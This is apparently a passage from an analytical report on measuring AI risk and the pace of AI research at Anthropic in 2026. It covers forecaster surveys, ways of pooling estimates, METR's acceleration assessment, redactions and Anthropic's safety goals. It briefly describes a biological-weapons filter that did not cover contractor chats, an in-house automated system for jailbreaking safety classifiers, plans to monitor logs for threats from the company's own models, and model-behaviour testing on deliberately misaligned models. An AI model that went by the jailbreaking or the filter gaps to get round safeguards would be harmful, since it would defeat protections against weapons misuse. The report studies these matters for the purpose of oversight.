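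Counting output instead of asking people has a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the gain in a researcher's output would be well below eightfold, but it was above twofold in every model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. Either way, rejecting the twelvefold figure doesn't imply that the real gain is small. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's view that the interviews and surveys, though "challenging to interpret", fit with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

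METR's survey has weaknesses too. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Two of the value questions were meant to be equivalent but got noticeably different answers. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may have overcorrected. For companies that want to track how much research is speeding up, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of individual workers.

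A developer can still use rough self-reports as a warning. The October figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, Mythos 5. Neither number is a credible measure of research progress, but a doubling is a good reason to measure it better. A threshold such as "add safeguards when staff report a fivefold gain" would be much harder to defend, because nobody knows how much progress a fivefold answer corresponds to.

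### Forecasters who argued for months

Anthropic's staff had at least used the model they were judging, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so estimates of its probability have to rest on less direct evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, has run several of the main studies of these estimates.

Its first large tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on AI and other dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth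 of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%. These gaps hardly narrowed over the months of discussion.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the AI experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. The result is a reason to doubt low risk estimates that depend on slow progress. It does not show that the experts' 3% estimate is right, because someone can correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

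The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It chose 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them debate for eight weeks in 2023. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The two sides also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but even the best ones they found would have left most of the gap between them in place.

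The two groups were closer over longer periods. Asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of about 30% and the worried about 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how quickly society could adapt. In setting safety goals, the two sides are unlikely to agree on a deadline for a safeguard, but they might agree on a capability that should trigger it, since a sceptic who thinks that capability is decades away loses little by promising to act when it comes.

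Conditional questions are more useful for this purpose than a single probability for the century. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their orders. On those medians, the safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk. A developer could use these figures in the kind of calculation described earlier, although they are still opinions.

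Most of these experts did not expect AI to reach that level in the laboratory test before 2030, but a separate test found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. A safety plan based on the experts' date would have been years late, while one based on their conditional estimate would have called for safeguards immediately. The survey by Parry and colleagues found that the laboratory trial with novices then moved opinion slightly the other way.

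METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study that used conditional questions about automated research. Forecasters considered whether AI progress might triple in pace and what would follow if it did, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a higher chance of catastrophe. Asking these questions separately shows whether two people disagree about the acceleration or about its effects.

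Also in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a standing panel of more than 300 AI experts, who answer new questions regularly. The panel can show whether experts change their minds as evidence arrives. Many of its questions resolve within a few years, so the institute can check who was right.

### Combining estimates that disagree

A developer with several forecasts often wants one number to compare with its limit, and that number can depend more on how the developer combines the forecasts than on any new evidence. Suppose three forecasters put the probability of some harm at 0.1%, 1% and 20%.

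The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are:

(0.1% + 1% + 20%) / 3 = 7.0%

The median is the middle estimate, 1%. The third method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For a probability *p*, the odds are *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), so the three forecasts become 0.001001, 0.010101 and 0.25. The geometric mean multiplies the *n* odds and takes the *n*th root:

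pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*) = (0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.25)^(1/3) = 0.0136

Converting the odds back to a probability with *p* = *o* / (1 + *o*) gives 1.3%. If the developer's limit were 2%, the mean of the same three forecasts would exceed it, but the other two methods would give results within it.

The table shows how each result responds when one forecaster gives a different answer.

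| Method | Original estimates | Lowest is 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | Highest is 10% instead of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0% | 7.0% | 3.7% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 0.14% | 1.0% |

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the three forecasters has the correct model of the world and each is equally likely to be that one, because the overall probability is then the sum of a third of each estimate. The mean suits a developer that worries about large losses, because it gives weight to a minority's warning. But the highest estimate supplies 95% of the total here, so one careless or alarmist forecaster can determine the result.

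A median protects against that, so it is a sensible choice for a large survey in which some people misread the question or answer at random. But it ignores how worried the most worried people are. If the third forecaster moved from 20% to 90%, the median would still be 1%. The median is also unstable when opinion is split between two groups. With 11 people at 0.12% and ten at 20%, it is 0.12%, but if one person moves from the lower group to the higher, it jumps to 20%.

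The geometric mean of odds makes most sense when the forecasters are similarly well informed and their errors are proportional, so that one is as likely to be ten times too high as another is to be ten times too low. If a study doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds also double, and the result is the same whether the update comes before or after the answers are combined. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 11.8% in this example and combining first gives 13.1%. The weakness of the geometric mean is that it gives great influence to anyone who claims to be nearly certain that the harm will not happen. In the table, one such person cuts the result to about a tenth, and a forecaster who answered exactly zero would reduce it to zero.

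The same choice arises when experts give whole ranges, as they do for the Bayesian networks described earlier. If one expert thinks AI multiplies an attacker's success by about 1.05 and another thinks by about 2, averaging their distributions gives a curve with a peak near each estimate. Multiplying the distributions, the counterpart of the geometric mean, gives more weight to values that both consider possible. It may produce a single peak around 1.5 that neither expert believes in, and it fails if their ranges do not overlap.

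A single figure hides this kind of split. Three forecasters who all answered 1% would have the same median as the three in the example, one of whom thinks the risk is ten times the 2% limit. Before relying on the median, the developer should find out what that forecaster assumes about the model or its users that the others do not, and whether a test could check that assumption.

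## Observation of real use and real progress

A developer can also examine its records of how people used its models, whether its safeguards ran, and how much each new model improved on the last. These records cover real work at full scale, so there is less need to argue about how well a test task represents the real one. But because nobody assigned anything at random, they are much better evidence of what happened than of why. If a company's output doubles in a year in which it adopted a better model, hired more researchers and bought more chips, its records will show the doubling but not what caused it.

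### A filter that was not running

Records can show whether a safeguard was switched on. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not cover chats with contractors until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. A commentary on that document, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

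Attempts to break through the classifiers would probably not have revealed the gap, because they test how well a classifier works where it runs, and a filter's protection also depends on its coverage. Suppose a classifier screens 90% of dangerous requests and blocks 95% of those it screens. It then blocks 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of all dangerous requests, which would fail the 90% standard in the earlier invented example. Even that figure assumes that dangerous requests are spread evenly, whereas someone who knew of an unscreened route would send all their requests through it.

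The gap probably mattered less than it would have in a public product, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public. It still undermined the earlier rating. A developer could guard against this by setting a separate goal for coverage, such as having classifiers screen at least 99.9% of conversations every week on each route into the model. It could then check its logs to see whether it had met the goal, provided that they covered every route.

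In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. Anthropic's policy does commit it to reporting noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what it had described, but Anthropic wrote that policy and decides which cases are noteworthy.

### A threshold for the pace of research

It is much harder to tell from records whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic has a threshold for this because it thinks faster AI research could quickly create dangers in other fields, such as weapons development. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, from February 2026, described the threshold as two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, compressed into one.

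Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was in force in the autumn. Under this version, the company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration". To meet this second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

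Progress at twice the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate would produce a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year, not 18. Anthropic also distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, since twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Staff reports of a twelvefold gain, even if accurate, would therefore not show that the company had crossed the threshold.

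Since version 3.0, Anthropic has compared its pace with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year on some index, and human researchers then found better methods that raised it to 14 for three generations. Doubling now means reaching 28 points a year instead of 20, so a company progressing at 24 would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. The change makes sense if the worry is that AI will improve itself faster and faster, but at 24 points a year, people preparing safeguards have the same amount of time whatever causes the progress.

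OpenAI's comparable threshold, described earlier, amounts to a fivefold acceleration, so a company could be well past Anthropic's line and far short of OpenAI's.

Anthropic counts expected acceleration towards its threshold, with good reason. By the time a faster trend shows up in the scores of finished models, the research behind those models is over. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the same point to investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. In October the company warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had occurred, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. Counting expectations allows the company to act sooner, but outsiders can check a forecast only by waiting or by seeing the evidence behind it.

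### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's staff, who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic gave them scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, counts of code, internal surveys and forecasts for future models. They could also see which employees the company credited with particular advances. According to METR's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, about 15 interviews with key staff covered a wide range of questions but left out some especially sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

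METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main quantitative evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the models' scores had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's range is wider than this interval because the interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the index, and METR also had doubts about what the index measures.

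Outsiders could not see much of the acceleration. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. The system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had given the acceleration as 1.7 times. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz writes that, from the public models alone, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

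METR had not expected this result. AI progress depends heavily on computing power, and further research effort tends to bring diminishing returns, so its staff had thought a large acceleration would need a remarkable increase in some other input. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR could still have misread the evidence, but it did not set out to find a doubling.

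### Estimating a change in slope

The simplest way to measure an acceleration is to fit a line that can bend once:

score(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *T*)

Here *t* is time in years, *a* is the score at the start and *T* is the date when the pace may have changed. The last term is zero before *T*, so the score rises by *b* points a year until then and by *b* + *c* afterwards. The acceleration is the ratio of the two slopes, (*b* + *c*) / *b*. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 afterwards, the ratio is 1.9.

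The ratio is sensitive to the earlier slope. If the 10 points came from an unusually slow period and the normal pace was 12.5, the ratio falls to 19 / 12.5 = 1.52 without any change in the recent data. One of METR's reasons for doubt is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

The recent slope is uncertain too, because each model is only one point and a couple of strong models at the end can tilt the whole line. An analyst can estimate this uncertainty by refitting the line to many random selections of the models and seeing how much the ratio varies. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the index is not precise enough to show whether the pace had doubled. An analyst who chooses *T* by looking for where the line seems to bend also has to allow for that choice, since random variation alone will make some lines appear to bend.

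A single jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year and a new training method adds 9 points once. Scores rise by 19 points that year, as they would if progress had become 1.9 times as fast. The next year they rise by 10 again, whereas a faster trend would add another 19. A company can tell the two apart only by testing later models, and it may not want to wait for them if it is worried about acceleration.

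Epoch AI tried to separate such explanations by fitting several kinds of curve to part of the data from 2023 onwards and checking how well each predicted the rest. On three of four measures of AI progress, it found strong evidence that one straight line did not fit. The best fit across those three used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. Several other curves also fitted each measure well on its own, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. This shows that a new kind of model can speed up progress without AI having automated any research.

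The choice of scale also affects the ratio. Nobody knows whether a rise from 130 to 140 on the index represents as much progress as a rise from 150 to 160. The index also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR warns that progress on these may exaggerate general progress. But METR also found signs that the index understates progress, since it had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

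### How much of it was AI

Anthropic was using more computing power to train its models every year, but METR is confident that this growth had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration. That rules out the most obvious alternative to AI as the cause. Other alternatives remain, such as better ideas from human researchers, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

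METR estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but considers that number highly uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and seldom made advances on its own. Their account is consistent with the 80% figure but doesn't prove it, because nobody could observe Anthropic in the same months without AI.

AI's share of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's threshold is double the rate it would expect without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, other causes added 0.18. On this simple reading, the pace without AI would have been 1.18 and the threshold would be 2.36, well above 1.9. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8, other causes would have added 0.36. The threshold would then be double 1.36, or 2.72, and the pace would just exceed it. The calculation is crude, since AI and human ideas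 make each other more productive and their effects do not simply add up. But it shows that an estimate of "about twice" the old pace is not enough to establish that Anthropic had met its own definition.

Anthropic could get better causal evidence by giving each new internal model to its research teams in random order, a few weeks apart, and comparing teams that had the model with teams still waiting. Because teams share code and ideas, some of the benefit would reach the teams still waiting, so the comparison would understate it. Effects on long projects would also be hard to see in a few weeks. But unlike a trend line, this method would compare teams working in the same month with the same supply of chips.

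### Where Anthropic and METR differed

Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covered the period up to 15 July, presented a milder picture. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says Anthropic's position was that AI made research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed. Zinner quotes Anthropic's estimate that early indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

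METR reviewed this part of the document with access to the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's statement was literally true because the factor was less than 2, but a reader would not have guessed how close to 2 it was.

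Anthropic's statements in November seem to contradict each other as well. Its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that the company does not believe the model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, an amendment to the prospectus stated that Anthropic had met it.

| Date (2026) | Source | What it covers | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Up to 15 July | Less than double |
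| 5 November | METR's review of the Risk Report | Up to 15 July | Private figures imply 1.97; plausibly crossed |
| 5 November | METR's own assessment | October | About double; 1.9 on the index |
| 9 November | System card | Mythos 5.2 alone | Not met, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Amended prospectus | Expected models and overall pace | Met |

Little of this disagreement was about data. METR took the 1.97 figure from Anthropic's own numbers, and its later assessment also used the company's records. The October figures covered newer models than the August ones, which explains part of the change. METR objected mainly to how the public version of the August document presented the evidence.

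The two November statements use different definitions. The system card is about one model, while the prospectus is about where the company's research as a whole is heading. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Someone could therefore accept METR's figure of 1.9 and agree that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but still accept that Anthropic had crossed it based on the company's expectations.

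Researchers also drew different inferences, even within METR, Anthropic's reviewer. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, read the later assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The policy leaves plenty of room for such disagreement because it requires judgements about what the pace of progress would be without AI and whether automation "plausibly" explains enough of the increase.

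Anthropic's decision was more cautious than one based on observed progress alone, since METR's central estimate was just below 2. This may be partly because Anthropic was selling shares. A company doing so has a strong reason to disclose risks, because investors can sue over any it conceals. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. It could have let others check the decision by publishing a forecast, such as 2.5 times the baseline pace by a given month, and later the result.

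Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including from its own staff and models. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Most of these measures would be useful even if the acceleration were smaller than expected, so a false alarm would do relatively little harm. If Anthropic treats its models as having crossed the threshold, its policy also requires an outside review of any Risk Report whose redactions would prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions.

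### The cost of the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR could publish its conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, which they did. The material it could not publish included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its decision five days later.

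Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

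This is a good reason to hide a training method that other companies could copy. It is a weaker reason to hide results that do not reveal Anthropic's methods, such as a forecast of the overall pace with its range of uncertainty. Rivals could still learn from a bare forecast how much is possible, and a company about to list its shares has financial reasons to control such numbers. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the removed material was dangerous to share and how much was only valuable to keep secret.

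METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore cannot check whether weighing it differently would change the conclusion, and have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal. They have some reason to rely on that judgement, because METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for its assessments. But the companies do give METR free access to their models, and it needs their cooperation to do this work.

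Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The assessment was about whether agents might act against their developers' wishes, so it probably involved fewer secrets about how to speed up research.

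The terms for outside reviewers may improve. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems in October. The arrangement allows only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. The same article cites an earlier Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. McCandlish describes the new arrangement as separate from the November assessment.

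Anthropic could also let a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, examine the same material and publish only its own estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share in it. Anthropic would not have to make any training methods public. If the second evaluator also estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 and an AI share of about 80%, readers would have less reason to worry that the result depended on METR's judgement. If it estimated an acceleration of 1.4, they would learn that the evidence supports more than one reading.

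## What happened to the goals that companies published

AI companies have published safety goals since 2023, and the outcomes of some are now known. As evidence, the histories of these goals are more like medical case reports, which describe what happened to a single patient, than like trials or trend lines. A case report can show that something is possible and suggest why a treatment failed, but it cannot show how often the treatment works.

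Companies also choose which goals to publish, and they usually write the test of success and judge the result themselves. Outsiders don't hear about unpublished goals that a company quietly drops. There is no comparison group to show whether a company that met a published goal would have done the same work without publishing it. The number of cases is also very small. Anthropic said it was "highly confident" of meeting two of the goals it set in February 2026, and it met both, but a company that succeeds only half the time would meet both a quarter of the time.

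### From a promise to pause to a list of plans

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required higher levels for more capable models. If the company became able to build such models before it had the required safeguards in place, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, notes that this version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe.

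Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Under the new version of its policy, it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. The new version also dropped prespecified tests and extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic admitted that its latest round had finished three days late and argued that the three-month interval led to rushed work.

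In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for AI Safety Level 3. The old version excluded only attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded attacks by all sophisticated insiders. Later that month the company applied Level 3 for the first time, as a precaution, to Claude Opus 4. Changing a standard just before having to meet it looks like lowering the standard to make sure of meeting it. A kinder explanation is that the company learned what the standard meant only when it tried to apply it. Staff had disagreed about whether it required Anthropic to stop its own engineers from stealing a model they were authorised to use, which would have been very hard to achieve in the time available.

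Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections among its own plans, but made protection against theft by the most capable states a recommendation for the industry. It also promised regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it calls "not hard commitments" but will grade in public.

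The new policy still requires a delay in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before proceeding. If all its serious rivals can make such an argument, it must match them before proceeding. Neither rule covers a close race against a rival with weaker safeguards. In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers such a race the most likely situation. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not oblige it to pause.

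### How a costly threshold can bend an assessment

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023 and later led the writing of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. He argues that the safeguards for the old policy's upper thresholds would have had to withstand attacks by states, and he saw no way to build them in time without halting development, perhaps for years. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach those thresholds within two years. In Karnofsky's view, declaring that a model had crossed one could have done the company enormous damage and the public little good, because ambiguous evidence would not have persuaded other companies or governments to follow.

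Everyone involved in an assessment therefore had a reason to find that the model fell short or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

The mechanism is plausible. If a false alarm means a week of extra work, assessors may declare a threshold crossed when they think there is a 20% chance that it has been. If it means a year without new models, the same people will want much stronger evidence. Such pressure might produce a procedure like the one-sided follow-up in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, although that follow-up may have had an innocent cause.

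If Karnofsky is right, assessments should have become franker once the pause requirement was gone. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for research acceleration, which no longer required a halt. This fits the prediction, but the share sale gave the company another reason to be frank. Its August Risk Report came out under the same milder policy, and METR criticised it for understatement, so dropping the pause evidently did not remove every reason to play down a result.

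Another remedy would be to keep the consequence and give the assessment to someone who would not be harmed by it. Karnofsky is cautious about this because there are few suitable reviewers, and a company would struggle to answer an unreasonable reviewer in public when the evidence is secret. This difficulty is real, but it is a reason to train and fund reviewers as well as to soften the policy.

Karnofsky concludes that a published goal works best when it is ambitious, achievable and beneficial under many circumstances. The old policy's goal of making models resist jailbreaks for weapons-related requests met these criteria fairly well. Achieving it required many departments with other priorities to cooperate, and they did so more readily because the goal was public and backed by the leadership, though Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Security against states was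 not achievable in the time expected. The focus on preventing theft of model weights may also have failed to be beneficial under many circumstances, because it drew attention away from the many small, dull improvements that protect against most kinds of attack.

A company that follows these criteria will set only achievable goals and leave out measures that are necessary but too hard, so meeting every goal does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic put the harder measures in its recommendations for the industry, where readers can see what its own goals omit, but no company has to adopt those measures.

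### Why Anthropic would not promise to pause alone

Anthropic's official reason for the change is about competitors and is independent of Karnofsky's point about assessments. It would hold even if every assessment were perfectly honest, because the total danger depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

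A company that pauses removes its own contribution to the danger. The world ends up less safe only if something outweighs that, such as a careless rival gaining customers and influence, or the loss of research that needs the strongest models. Both effects are plausible, but Anthropic doesn't estimate their size, and any rival could use the same reasoning to justify going ahead.

The old exception also depended on rivals, but it was narrower. It applied when another company had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without proper safeguards, so that Anthropic would add little to the danger. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first, when its added risk may not be small.

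Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead. A treaty that lets the parties check on one another can solve that problem. Karnofsky doubts that the model fits, because some companies just behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity and do not want a general slowdown. If so, an agreement among willing companies will not be enough, and governments will have to bind the rest.

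Williams and Freund therefore argue that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. One of its current goals is to publish proposals by 15 January 2027 for how governments could influence the pace of AI development, though it can also meet this goal by explaining why it decided not to publish any.

### The Roadmap, goal by goal

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of each goal that the company has completed, changed or dropped, so readers can compare results with what the company promised.

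| Goal | Set (2026) | Target date | Stated confidence | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security projects | 19 February | 1 April 2026 | High | Begin one to three projects and set further goals | Recorded as met on 2 April |
| Review data retention | 19 February | 1 April 2026 | High | Write an internal report, then set a new goal or announce that there will be none | Report finished on 29 March; no new goal |
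| Plan a highly secure research environment | 2 April | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | None given | List the components needed and estimate costs and timelines | "Broadly achieved" |
| Verify which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September 2026 | None given | Build a prototype | Prototype built |
| Propose policies to governments | 19 February | 1 July 2026 | None given | Share a set of ambitious proposals | Recorded as met on 8 July |
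| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 19 February | 1 October 2026 | Moderate to high, depending on the part | Several processes and assessments | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks in-house | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Produce findings more substantial than those of outside participants | Recorded as met on 6 October |

Three more of the original goals are still open. By 1 January 2027 Anthropic aims to investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human involvement, and to keep and analyse central records of all critical AI development. By 1 July 2027 it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements.

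The jailbreak goal has the clearest result. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological-weapons classifiers, and compared it with outsiders who had attacked them for rewards between April and September 2026. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system did better than the best human entry in 23 and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

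The 24 results are not independent, because the same eight questions recur with related classifiers. But the system came out ahead on all eight questions, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the two sides were evenly matched. A more serious weakness is that Anthropic has not yet described how the system works or how it scored the entries, though it plans to. The comparison also differs slightly from what Anthropic promised in February, which was to match what all the participants could find together, on chemical as well as biological weapons. A system could beat the best participant by finding one better way past a classifier, even if a hundred participants together had found 20 separate ways. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were also more substantial as a whole, but readers cannot check this.

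Anthropic planned a secure research environment to test, on a very small scale, how its work would run on isolated networks under extreme security. On 5 May, ten days before the first phase was due, it postponed the deadline by four and a half months to put people on more urgent security improvements. In its policy, Anthropic allows such changes but says it will try not to weaken goals just because it cannot carry them out. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that postpones a goal has found a better use for its staff or was about to miss the deadline. Anthropic did publish the old date, the new one and its reason, so readers can at least judge how often it postpones deadlines.

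In October Anthropic (2026) reported that it had listed the controls it would need and built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its work, but had done little on physical security, which was part of the plan. The most useful result may be that the company changed its mind about isolating systems, a change that a simple record of "met" or "missed" would leave out. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon.

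In Claude's Constitution, Anthropic describes the character and values it wants its models to have. The goal was to keep the public text up to date, check a sample of training data against it, and assess each major model's behaviour, partly with interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic would also test those assessments thoroughly, for example on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

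In July Anthropic changed the first part, a promise to update the public text within 90 days of an internal change. The 90 days would now start when it deployed a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification, though it gives the company more time. In October it reported that it had kept the text current and used interpretability in all recent assessments, but had tested its arguments less extensively than intended. The check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. It then retired the whole goal while it reconsiders "which goals are most effective for alignment", and kept only the promise to update the text.

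### Why jailbreaks were easier to specify than alignment

A jailbreak attempt has a visible outcome, because the classifier either blocks the dangerous answer or lets it through. Anthropic could also compare its system with human attackers, so it only had to show that the system found better jailbreaks than people did. It did not need to know how many jailbreaks exist.

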